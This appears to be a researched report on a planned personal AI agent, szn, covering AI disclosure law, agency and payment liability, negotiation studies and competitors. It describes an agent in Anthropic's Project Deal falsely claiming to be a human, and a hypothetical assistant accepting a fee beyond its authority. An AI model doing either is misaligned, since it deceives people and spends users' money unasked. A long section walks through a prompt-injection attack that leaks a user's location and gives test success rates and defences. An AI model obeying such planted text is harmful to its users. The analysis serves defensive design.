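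An agent whose errors cluster completes more purchases correctly than the simple formula predicts for the same average error rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases of 25 steps each and gets 2% of the steps wrong, for a total of 50 errors. If the errors occur independently, about 40 purchases will contain at least one. If they come in groups of five, only ten purchases will fail, with five errors each.

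Some steps also matter more than others. A wrong click on a search page wastes a few seconds, but a wrong part number ruins the purchase. A purchase can fail even when the agent makes no mistakes, for example if a shop blocks the agent or a pump sells out during checkout.

Customers can catch only some mistakes when asked to confirm an order. Most people would notice a total of $140 or an old delivery address, but few would notice one wrong digit in a part number unless szn's approval request included the photo of the label and the shop's list of compatible models.

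## An assistant with its own name, email address and phone number

Getting a dishwasher repaired usually means writing to a repair shop, waiting for an answer and agreeing on a time. Gupta's plan is for each szn assistant to do this under its own name. Suppose a customer, Dana Hill, has an assistant named Robin. Robin could approach the shop in one of these ways:

- Openly, as an assistant. The email comes from Robin's address and explains that Robin is an AI writing for Dana.
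- From Dana's own account. The shop sees Dana's address and assumes that Dana wrote the message. ChatGPT's plugin for the Mac works like this, as Hall (2026) reported in *ChatGPT update adds Apple Messages integration on Mac*.
- As a human. The email comes from Robin's address, but Robin lets the shop believe it is a person, perhaps Dana's secretary.

A separate address keeps Robin out of Dana's account, but Robin could still pass as human. Gupta has not announced how szn's assistants will introduce themselves.

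szn's company could buy most of this identity ready-made. AgentPhone offers agents their own numbers for calls, SMS, WhatsApp and iMessage, according to its launch post on Y Combinator's site. A competitor, Inkbox, adds an email address, as described in Y Combinator's *Give your AI agents email, phone, iMessage and an internet address*. Both posts are sales pitches. An email address costs almost nothing and an ordinary phone number about a dollar a month, but iMessage is more expensive, because each number that Lindy ran itself needed its own set of Apple devices, according to Aziz.

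### What separate addresses make possible

Robin can open an account at a parts shop and receive the confirmation code without reading Dana's email or texts. If the repair shop writes at 7 a.m. with two free slots, Robin can answer before Dana is awake. Robin's mailbox also records who offered what, as long as szn lets customers see it. Phone calls are harder to document, because about a dozen US states, including California, generally require everyone's consent to record a private call.

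Dana can also cut Robin off easily. Closing one address and one number stops the correspondence and leaves Dana's own accounts alone.

Receipts, warranty notices and password resets go to Robin's address, so Dana may lose access to accounts that Robin opened if Dana leaves szn or the company closes. Phone companies also reassign old numbers, so a stranger could later receive a code meant for Robin. szn could forward messages for a few months and help departing customers move their accounts to their own addresses.

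### What separate addresses complicate

Robin will have trouble with identity checks. Banks and insurers usually discuss an account only with its holder or someone the holder has authorised. Robin might get further by claiming to be Dana, but a separate identity should avoid that kind of impersonation. Many websites also won't send verification codes to internet-based phone numbers, which agents usually have.

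Spam filters are another obstacle. Email providers judge a message partly by its sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. If all szn assistants share a domain, one assistant that sends unwanted emails to 200 plumbers could cause other customers' emails to land in spam folders. Phone carriers may also label calls from an unfamiliar number as likely spam.

A repair shop that does read the message has to decide whether the booking is real before it sends a technician. It can't easily tell whether Dana lives at the address or has allowed Robin to spend money, so it may ask for a deposit or insist on speaking to Dana. szn could make the booking easier to verify by copying Dana on the email or giving the shop a confirmation link.

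### When the assistant must disclose that it is an AI

The clearest rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has required this disclosure since 2 August 2026. Amendments delayed other parts of the Act but left this requirement in place. A company that provides an AI system for direct interaction with people must design it to inform them, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

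This disclosure duty protects anyone who deals with the system, including a receptionist at a repair shop in Lyon who has never heard of szn. An email signed "Robin" would not make it obvious that an AI wrote it. The duty falls on the provider, so szn's company could not leave the disclosure to Dana. It would matter only if szn operated in the EU, which Gupta has not announced.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Robin could probably ask for a repair quote without saying that it is an AI, because the request itself would be honest. The law defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and apps, so it may not cover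 private emails, texts or phone calls. Legislators have since proposed a broader duty for bots to identify themselves.

The main US rule for phone calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A caller using such a voice generally needs the recipient's prior consent to call a mobile phone, and must state at the start who is responsible for the call. Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

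Many self-employed repairers advertise a mobile number, which arguably invites calls from customers, but it is unclear whether that includes calls from a customer's software. Calling a shop's business landline carries less risk, because the consent rule for landlines covers only residential ones.

The federal rule requires callers to identify the responsible party, but not to disclose that they are using AI. The FCC proposed a specific AI disclosure requirement in 2024 but does not appear to have adopted it. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a court could reject the FCC's view that AI voices are "artificial".

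szn could meet the disclosure duties by having each assistant open with a sentence such as "I'm Robin, an AI assistant for Dana Hill." Some shops would ignore the message, and the sentence would not solve the problem of consent to calls.

### Who has to honour what the assistant agrees to

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. An agent with authority can commit the principal to a contract. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that actual authority includes what the principal has expressly allowed and what the agent can reasonably believe the principal wants.

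Apparent authority depends on what the other party reasonably believes because of the principal's words or conduct. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls it ostensible authority and adds that the other party must have relied on that belief.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* illustrates apparent authority with a bar manager who tells a distributor that she may buy new products for the bar. The example is slightly misleading, because an agent's own assurance is normally not enough. The distributor can rely on the manager's assurance mainly because the bar gave her that job. Likewise, Robin could not create apparent authority just by telling a repair shop that Dana had approved the booking.

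Under a related rule, Dana could be liable for losses a shop suffered by relying on a mistaken belief that Robin was acting for Dana, if Dana knew of the belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The rule appears in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, which reproduces parts of an influential summary of American agency law.

#### Why software is not a legal agent

The same Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A program is not a legal person, so it cannot consent to work for someone or pay damages. Robin therefore owes Dana none of a human agent's duties, which *AI agent agency* lists as loyalty, obedience, care and candour.

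The lack of a duty of loyalty matters because users rarely program their own agents. Stocker and Lehr describe the risk that an agent quietly favours "shadow principals", such as its provider or advertisers. Unlike Robin, szn's company is a legal person and could be Dana's agent if it agreed to act for Dana and under Dana's control, but its terms of service may well rule this out.

#### The rules on electronic agents

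The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law adopted by every US state except New York, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person or another electronic agent, even if nobody has reviewed the terms. According to the official comments, the intention needed for a contract comes from people's programming and use of the machine.

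*Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, concludes that responsibility seems to fall on the user by default. New York would probably reach a similar result through the federal E-SIGN Act, which recognises contracts made by electronic agents if their actions are legally attributable to the person concerned.

UETA was drafted with preset programs in mind, and its comments leave it to the courts to adapt the rules if programs become more autonomous. The comments also treat an agent's programming and its use as reflecting the same intention, but Proskauer points out that a developer could program an agent to favour a partner's shop over better offers. UETA applies more clearly to an email or text than to a deal Robin makes aloud on the phone, because it deals with electronic records and signatures.

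Section 10 helps people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If a self-employed technician typed $18 instead of $180 and Robin gave no chance to correct it, the technician could cancel by promptly notifying Dana, provided they had not yet benefited from the deal. Dana could not use this rule to undo Robin's error, which would fall under the ordinary law of mistake.

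#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promises concerns the opposite situation, in which a company's software misled a customer. In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page on the airline's website ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to give Moffatt a refund.

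In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at a reduced fare. Rivers awarded Moffatt the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

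Dana would probably do no better by arguing that Robin, which has its own name and phone number, had made a promise itself. But the decision only weakly supports holding Dana to Robin's words. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. Rivers also relied on the care an airline owes consumers when giving them information, and a householder may not owe a repair shop the same care. The case bears more directly on what szn tells its own customers. If Robin assured Dana that szn charged nothing for cancelled bookings, the company could hardly avoid responsibility by blaming Robin.

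### A $180 call-out fee

Dana texts Robin, "Get the dishwasher looked at." A repair shop offers a next-day visit for a $180 call-out fee, with any repairs extra, and Robin accepts. Dana had not considered that the visit itself might cost money.

Desai and Riedl discuss a similar choice by a human assistant. At 3 p.m., an employer asks the assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask questions. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority, given the urgency and the lack of instructions.

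The dishwasher is a harder case. Dana asked for someone to look at it, which implies paying a normal fee for a visit. But a broken dishwasher is rarely urgent, and Robin could have texted Dana to ask. If other local shops charged $90, a reasonable assistant would not have assumed Dana would happily pay $180. A flooding kitchen would make the fee easier to justify, but without such an emergency, a human assistant who agreed to it would probably have exceeded their actual authority.

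Dana may still owe the money. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that principals usually try to escape liability by denying that an agency relationship existed or arguing that the agent exceeded its authority. Denying the relationship would not help Dana much, because Robin would then be a tool that Dana chose to use.

| What happened | Would Dana owe the $180? |
|---|---|
| Dana set no limit, and Robin accepted the fee | Probably, since the shop had no reason to doubt the acceptance |
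| Dana set a limit of $100, but the shop did not know | Probably; the limit matters mainly between Dana and szn's company |
| Robin told the shop that any fee over $100 needed Dana's approval | Probably not, because the shop knew that Robin could not accept alone |
| Dana learned of the fee and let the technician in anyway | Almost certainly, because Dana approved the deal by going ahead |

These are predictions from general rules, and a court could disagree, especially about the second case. Proskauer considers a user who asks for running shoes under $100 and gets a £250 pair from Britain. The firm thinks the user may be liable to the shop and then try to recover the loss from the agent's developer, whose terms will often disclaim liability.

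szn could avoid the dispute with a confirmation step for any fee the customer has not mentioned. Robin could also tell shops in its first message that Dana must approve the price.

### Whether a stronger model gets a better bargain

Robin could also have tried to negotiate the fee down. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. The agents posted offers and haggled on Slack without asking the employees for approval.

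Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees exchanged goods based on the results of one all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The stronger model got better bargains. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each. Across all four markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so a buyer with Opus saved about 12%. If the same percentage applied to the call-out fee, which is far from certain, Dana would save about $22. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

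The participants hardly noticed, rating Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A customer of szn might likewise be satisfied with an agent that regularly overpaid. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices.

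The participants were colleagues trading small items, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. Anthropic also cautions that Opus may have found better opportunities as well as negotiated better, so the estimated effect on prices could be too high.

Other experiments had more mixed results. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business and scored how well they bargained with suppliers. Accepting the first quote earned 0.50, and the models' scores ranged from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7. The choice of model made more difference than the supplier's bargaining style. But the agents rarely walked away. Only 73 of the 12,060 negotiations they concluded with honest suppliers ended without a deal. An agent with the same tendency might get the $180 fee reduced a little when it should have called another shop.

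*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that a more capable model does not necessarily get the buyer a better deal. In its simulated supply chain, greater capability led to more balanced deals rather than ones that favoured the model's own side. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison with Anthropic's results, but the findings are compatible if stronger models are better at avoiding bad deals but do not push for the best possible price.

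In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a program trained only on one-on-one negotiations made far fewer deals once it had to compete with rivals for scarce demand. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents negotiating in consumer markets overspent and agreed to unreasonable deals.

Project Deal also showed that an agent can start posing as a human without being asked to. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with an employee's dog, one agent claimed it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. If Robin made the same excuse to a repair shop, it would contradict its introduction as an AI, so szn would need to check later messages as well as the first.

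## Manipulated agents, wrong orders and who bears the loss

To get Dana's dishwasher repaired, Robin has to read replies from repair shops, and some may come from people who want to misuse an agent. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a page or message that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The attacker needs only a way to get text to the model, not a stolen password or a flaw in szn's software.

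The attack works because Dana's request, the company's standing instructions and a stranger's email all reach the language model as one run of text. Developers label the parts and train models to give a stranger's text no authority, but the labels are text too, and the training does not always work. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who writes that everything gets "glued together" before it reaches the model, so the model cannot reliably rank instructions by their source.

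### A repair quote that asks for Dana's location

Suppose Dana shares a live location with Robin through Find My and asks for three repair quotes. One of the replies comes from an impostor. It looks like a normal quote, but it presents the customer's current location as something the shop needs before it can confirm a visit. The attack could then unfold like this:

1. szn's software adds the email to the model's input.
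2. The model treats the request as part of booking the repair and asks the software for Dana's location.
3. The software has permission to read the location, so it returns it.
4. Robin sends the location to the impostor in a polite reply.

Robin is allowed to take each of these actions, so nothing looks like a break-in. The exchange is in Robin's mailbox, and Dana may never read it. Such requests are hard to filter out because a real repair shop does need Dana's home address. It doesn't need to know where Dana is at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, but a model trained to be helpful can miss the difference.

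### Private data, strangers' text and the power to act

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of them blocks the theft. The impostor's email would fail if Robin could not see Dana's location or could not reply.

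szn would have all three if it works as MacDailyNews describes, because it would see shared data, read web pages and write to vendors. Robin's separate mailbox keeps an attacker away from Dana's old emails, but anyone who learns Robin's address can send it text.

Letting an agent pay adds a risk that Willison's list does not cover. A thief can steal money without learning anything private if the agent reads the thief's text and can buy something, for instance from a fake shop with an attractive price on dishwasher pumps.

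### How often the attacks succeed

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety tests that a laboratory publishes when it releases the model.

Anthropic built 110 test environments for browser agents, each containing an attack the agent was certain to encounter, and made ten attempts in each. It ran the tests in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, with and without a set of safeguards called auto mode. Auto mode scans incoming content for planted instructions and separately blocks actions that look dangerous.

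| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Environments with a successful attack, without safeguards | The same, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |

Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only ten environments, about three times in each. If each attempt had independently had a 2.64% chance, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded in 1 − 0.9736^10 ≈ 23% of environments, or about 26 of them. An attack that works once is therefore likely to work again, which helps a criminal who can send the same email to thousands of agents.

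The zeros are encouraging but do not prove immunity. Even if attacks could succeed in 2.7% of such environments, none would succeed in a test of 110 about one time in twenty. Anthropic's testers also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

It therefore also used Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its attacks by practising on Claude models. Shade got 200 attempts per scenario. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, with or without scanning of incoming content. In coding tasks, a stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without scanning and 12.80% with it. Even with scanning, this version succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios.

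szn's work resembles the browser and screen tests much more than the coding test, in which Shade had trained on the very scenarios that Anthropic used. But the coding result contains a warning for any agent company. Without the scanning, all the successful attacks hit Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when Anthropic's safety filters block a request to Fable 5.1. An agent that passes some of its work to a weaker model can be manipulated through that model. szn's company might be tempted to use a cheaper model for routine emails from vendors, and those are exactly the messages an attacker can write.

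#### Other laboratories' models

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that covers coding, tool use and operating a computer, and includes attempts to trigger unwanted payments. Attackers had a 1.0% chance of success within 15 attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another laboratory, and between 24% and 53% against most others. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's general safety filters but without protections specific to prompt injection. Anthropic published this comparison with its competitors, but Gray Swan did the testing.

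Other laboratories have published less. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks and that Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models have quickly become harder to manipulate. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In the September test, 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in only 2 of 14 scenarios. The two tests may have differed in difficulty, so their results are only roughly comparable. Anthropic has also released a newer model, Fable 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed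 its system card in November.

These figures would apply to szn only if Gupta used one of these models. The figures with auto mode would apply only if szn also had similar safeguards. Anthropic describes auto mode as a feature of its own products, so a company that pays to use only the model may have to build its own version.

### Defences and what they cost

According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. An agent company therefore also has to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

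| Defence | What it stops | What it does not stop | What it costs the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Large thefts and, with a monthly cap, repeated small ones | Theft below the limit; leaks of private data | Bigger purchases wait until the customer raises the limit |
| Confirmation step | Any order or message that the customer reads and rejects | Requests that look right, or that the customer approves unread | A reply each time; an offer may expire overnight |
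| Restricted payment token | Charges by another shop, above the set amount or after the deadline | A wrong order at the right shop | Fewer shops to choose from, if some don't accept the token |
| Approved recipients | Messages, payments or parcels to strangers | An approved vendor whose mailbox a criminal controls | Approval for every new vendor and delivery address |
| Separate reading and acting | Planted instructions that would steer the agent's actions | False facts, such as an invented price | Slower answers, higher running costs and some failed tasks |

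Ordinary software should enforce all of these, because a planted instruction cannot change a limit the model cannot edit. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that software check every tool call against what the user has authorised, and that a human approve all payments, data exports and uses of passwords.

The law firm FBT Gibbons describes the signed mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol as a defence against injections that alter an agent's purchase. They work well if Dana signs the exact basket. If Dana has only signed general permission to spend up to $90 on a pump, an attacker can still steer Robin to a bad pump for $89.

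A list of approved recipients doesn't suit szn well, since one of its selling points is contacting vendors for its users. If Dana had to approve every repair shop before Robin could ask for a quote, Dana might as well write to the shops directly. A milder rule would let Robin write to new shops but share only the dishwasher's model number, the fault and Dana's postcode. Anything else would need Dana's approval. This would have stopped the impostor from getting Dana's location, with very little inconvenience to Dana.

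#### Keeping the reader away from the controls

The most ambitious defence separates reading from acting. One model reads the repair shop's email but has no tools and can only fill in a form with fields such as the call-out fee, the date and the time. Software checks that the fee is a number and the date is a valid date, then passes the form to a second model. This model can send messages and pay, but it never sees the email. If the email contains a planted request for Dana's location, the form has no field that could pass it on.

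The form also excludes useful information that nobody planned for. If the shop writes that its technician can't use the lift and will need help carrying the machine, the form has no field for that either. Robin could forward the email to Dana, but then Dana would be doing the work that szn was supposed to take over.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, plans an agent's actions from the user's request alone and tracks where each piece of data may go. It completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. A loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable for an agent that can spend money, but the benchmark used office-style tasks and may not predict how well the design would work with repair shops.

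Some companies use a lighter version. Microsoft marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, which is called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. This barely inconveniences the user, but the model still reads the planted text and can follow instructions in it.

### Whether people read what they approve

A confirmation step protects Dana only if Dana reads the request. Most requests will be fine, so Dana will get used to saying yes and may approve a bad one without reading it.

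The best evidence comes from a 2013 study in which Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings that a site's security certificate might be invalid, but only about a third of Firefox's. They ignored fewer than a quarter of either browser's malware and phishing warnings. People often dismiss warnings, but how often depends heavily on the design and on whether earlier warnings were false alarms.

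Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. This shows how rarely a user has a reason to say no, but not that users failed to read the requests, since most were probably reasonable. Claude Code now uses auto mode by default, so software makes many of these decisions.

The objection is a good argument only against asking about everything. szn could let Robin reorder coffee filters from a known shop without approval and ask only about new shops, new delivery addresses, unusual amounts and any request for private data. If Dana received two approval requests a month instead of forty, each would stand out more.

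If the model writes the approval request, an attacker who has manipulated the model may also influence what Dana reads. Software should instead copy the shop, item, total and delivery address directly from the checkout into the request.

### Which payment rules apply

If these defences fail, the customer's rights in the United States depend partly on the type of payment. The Truth in Lending Act and its implementing rules, Regulation Z, cover credit cards, while the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E cover debit cards and electronic bank transfers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) puts the usual caps on a customer's liability for unauthorised payments at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, if the customer notifies the bank properly.

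A debit card customer who reports an unauthorised transfer too late can lose more than $500. The customer has 60 days to report the transfer after the bank sends a statement showing it. A customer who misses that deadline may be liable for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented. But a bank cannot use its contract to make the customer liable for more than Regulation E allows, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains.

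Lawmakers wrote both sets of rules for people who lose a card or lend it to someone. As of November 2026, Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software, had found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation E. Chargeflow also reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents.

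### A fraudster's purchase

In the simplest case, a thief steals Dana's card number from szn's servers and uses it elsewhere. Dana never authorised the thief, so the usual caps on liability apply. Many card issuers waive even the $50.

The outcome is much less clear if a planted instruction makes Robin pay a fake shop. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. It generally excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the card or credentials to. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, warns that the limits on consumers' liability may therefore not apply when an agent pays. The association's members would benefit from this reading, but it has real support in the regulation's text.

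Dana could counter with the official commentary on Regulation E, which treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the card or credentials through fraud. Dana could argue that the attacker took control of the payment by deceiving Robin and was the one who started it.

The bank could reply that Robin had the card with Dana's permission, and that the attacker tricked Robin into paying but never had the card. Banks usually treat a payment as authorised if a con artist persuades the customer to send it, and they could argue the same for a payment by the customer's agent. This is probably the stronger argument under the current text, but no court appears to have decided the point.

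The answer may also depend on whom a court regards as the payer. If the court saw Robin merely as a tool, it might conclude that Dana had started the transfer, and Regulation E's protection against transfers made by other people would not help her. If it saw szn's company as the payer, the exception for a card that Dana had handed over could apply, and she could lose the protection that way too.

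Who bears the loss on a credit card payment depends on whether the person or agent that started it had actual, implied or apparent authority. An article on Mondaq calls this a broad standard that arguably covers an agent exceeding its actual authority. A fake shop should find it hard to rely on apparent authority because it knows about the fraud. An honest shop that received an injected order is in a better position to do so.

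Dana can at least limit later losses by telling the bank that szn may no longer make payments. Under Regulation E, transfers by someone the consumer gave the card to can count as unauthorised once the consumer has given that notice. Removing the card from szn's settings might not have the same legal effect, because the bank may never learn of it.

### An agent's mistake

Robin could buy the wrong pump without being attacked, just by misreading one digit. On a debit card, the closest comparison is a friend who borrows the card to buy one thing and buys another. The commentary on Regulation E makes the consumer fully liable when such a person goes beyond what the consumer authorized, unless the consumer has already told the bank to refuse that person's transfers.

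Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) points out that Regulation E requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. This would probably help if Robin approved $79 and the bank transferred $790. It is unlikely to help with the wrong pump, because the money went to the right shop in the right amount.

Credit cards give Dana somewhat more protection. According to the article on Mondaq, a customer can dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the shop listed the wrong compatible models, Dana has a good case. If the shop sent the pump that Robin ordered, it delivered as agreed, and Dana will mostly have to rely on the shop's return policy.

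People in the payments business also consider this unsettled. Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, asked, "Could the agent hallucinate and buy something we didn't tell it to buy?" According to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*, he said it wasn't clear who would have to fix such an error. Worldpay, a payment processor, says the division of liability among shops, card issuers and agent companies is largely unresolved outside simple fraud.

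Gupta's company could settle much of this itself by promising to refund its agent's mistakes. In ShopGym's tests, roughly 2% of baskets were wrong. If 2% of szn's orders were also wrong, the average order cost $80 and no shop accepted returns, refunds would cost the company $1.60 per order. That seems affordable, though a customer could falsely blame Robin for an order they had wanted.

How szn pays could also change who has to help Dana. If szn paid shops with its own card and billed Dana, Dana would have to dispute szn's bill and might have no direct claim against the shop through a bank. If szn held a balance for Dana, it might have to investigate errors itself. The CFPB says a company can count as a financial institution under Regulation E if it holds a consumer's account, or if it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers.

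### A purchase the customer regrets

Now suppose Robin orders the right pump, Dana approves it, and the dishwasher's only problem turns out to be a blocked hose. Dana authorised the payment and the shop delivered what it promised, so neither set of payment rules gives Dana a refund. Dana can return the pump if the shop allows it. In the European Union, Dana would usually have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason, but the United States has no general right of this kind.

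Vague instructions make it harder to tell regret from a mistake. If Dana asked for "a good replacement pump" and Robin chose an expensive one, Dana may sincerely believe that Robin got it wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine expects dissatisfied users to try to get their money back through returns or chargebacks, in which the customer's bank takes a payment back from the shop. A shop that sent the product Robin ordered will understandably object to paying for a misunderstanding between Dana and Robin.

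Dana's original message, the approval request and the final order would usually show what went wrong. szn's company would hold all three, and Dana might blame that company for the mistake. Customers therefore need their own copy of these records, preferably in the message thread, where the company cannot later change them.

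## How szn compares with other personal agents

szn has many competitors. By late September 2026, the founder of a site that tracks AI assistants had counted 122 of them, according to *“个人AI代理”凭什么收费？*, 鲍's account of a podcast by the venture capital firm a16z. Most were trying to do everything rather than specialise in an area such as travel or email.

Several of the best-known personal agents appeared within weeks of szn. Poke had already opened to the public in March, according to AppleInsider. SpaceXAI released a beta of Grok Bot on 11 August and passed 400,000 users within a month. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September and in Canada ten days later, as Blake reported. OpenAI presented its dots on 29 September, two days after the news about szn. Anthropic released a research preview of an agent called Claude Duet on 21 October, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes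 Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*.

| Agent | Where the user talks to it | What it can do by itself | Own number or email address | Where it runs | Price and availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| szn, as announced | iMessage; an app later | Browse, buy, write to vendors | Both, for each customer | Undisclosed, probably the company's servers | Price undisclosed; October launch unconfirmed |
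| Poke | Messages for Business, SMS, Telegram; WhatsApp in some countries | Send emails, set reminders, create images | Unconfirmed | The company's servers | Open to the public; price unconfirmed |
| Instinct | iMessage, WhatsApp, SMS, email, phone | Book travel, shop, cancel subscriptions, phone businesses | Both | A cloud computer of its own | Free; by invitation in October |
| Muse | WhatsApp and its own app | Send emails, fill in forms, book trips | Unconfirmed | A separate virtual machine for the agent | Free; US and Canada, not yet Europe |
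| Grok Bot | Unconfirmed | Work in the background | Unconfirmed | A cloud computer for each agent | Beta in September; price unconfirmed |
| ChatGPT's dots | ChatGPT, Slack, Teams; iMessage or RCS for some US subscribers | Watch bills and prices, sign in to websites; the user approves purchases | Texts only with its owner; email address planned | A cloud computer for each dot | $20 a month as part of ChatGPT Plus; worldwide |
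| Siri in iOS 27 | Voice or text on Apple devices | Act inside some apps, draft messages | No; it acts for the user | The device and Apple's servers | No separate charge; Apple held the new version back from the EU in June |

Reports from early December confirm the prices of dots and Muse. The latest information on Instinct's invitations is from mid-October, and the latest on Grok Bot is from late September, so both may be out of date.

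The column on abilities relies heavily on the companies' own descriptions. For example, Beebom Gadgets' *Poke Is the First AI Agent to Work Natively Inside Apple's iMessage* describes a promotional video in which a user asks Poke to book a restaurant table. One chosen example doesn't show how often such bookings fail.

The agents also differ in how much they do without asking. A dot can fill in saved passwords with permission, but its owner has to approve every purchase, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). Instinct leaves more of the checking to software. Its founder, Noah Shinn, described a separate system that checks actions before they happen and can block them or ask the user, in an interview translated in 虎嗅网's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026). 智东西's *14人、估值671亿，造出Meta Muse劲敌* (2026) reported that some early users still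 worried that Instinct might take sensitive actions without enough confirmation.

szn's separate identity is less novel than Martin suggested in September. Instinct already had its own phone number and email address. OpenAI lets users name their dots and plans to give them email addresses, so that people can copy a dot into a conversation about scheduling.

### Instinct's rise

On 28 September, the day after szn became known, Instinct announced that it had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion. Dotson (2026) reports in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* that Sequoia Capital, Benchmark and Coatue took part. A month earlier, Instinct had raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. The company was about a year old and had 14 employees.

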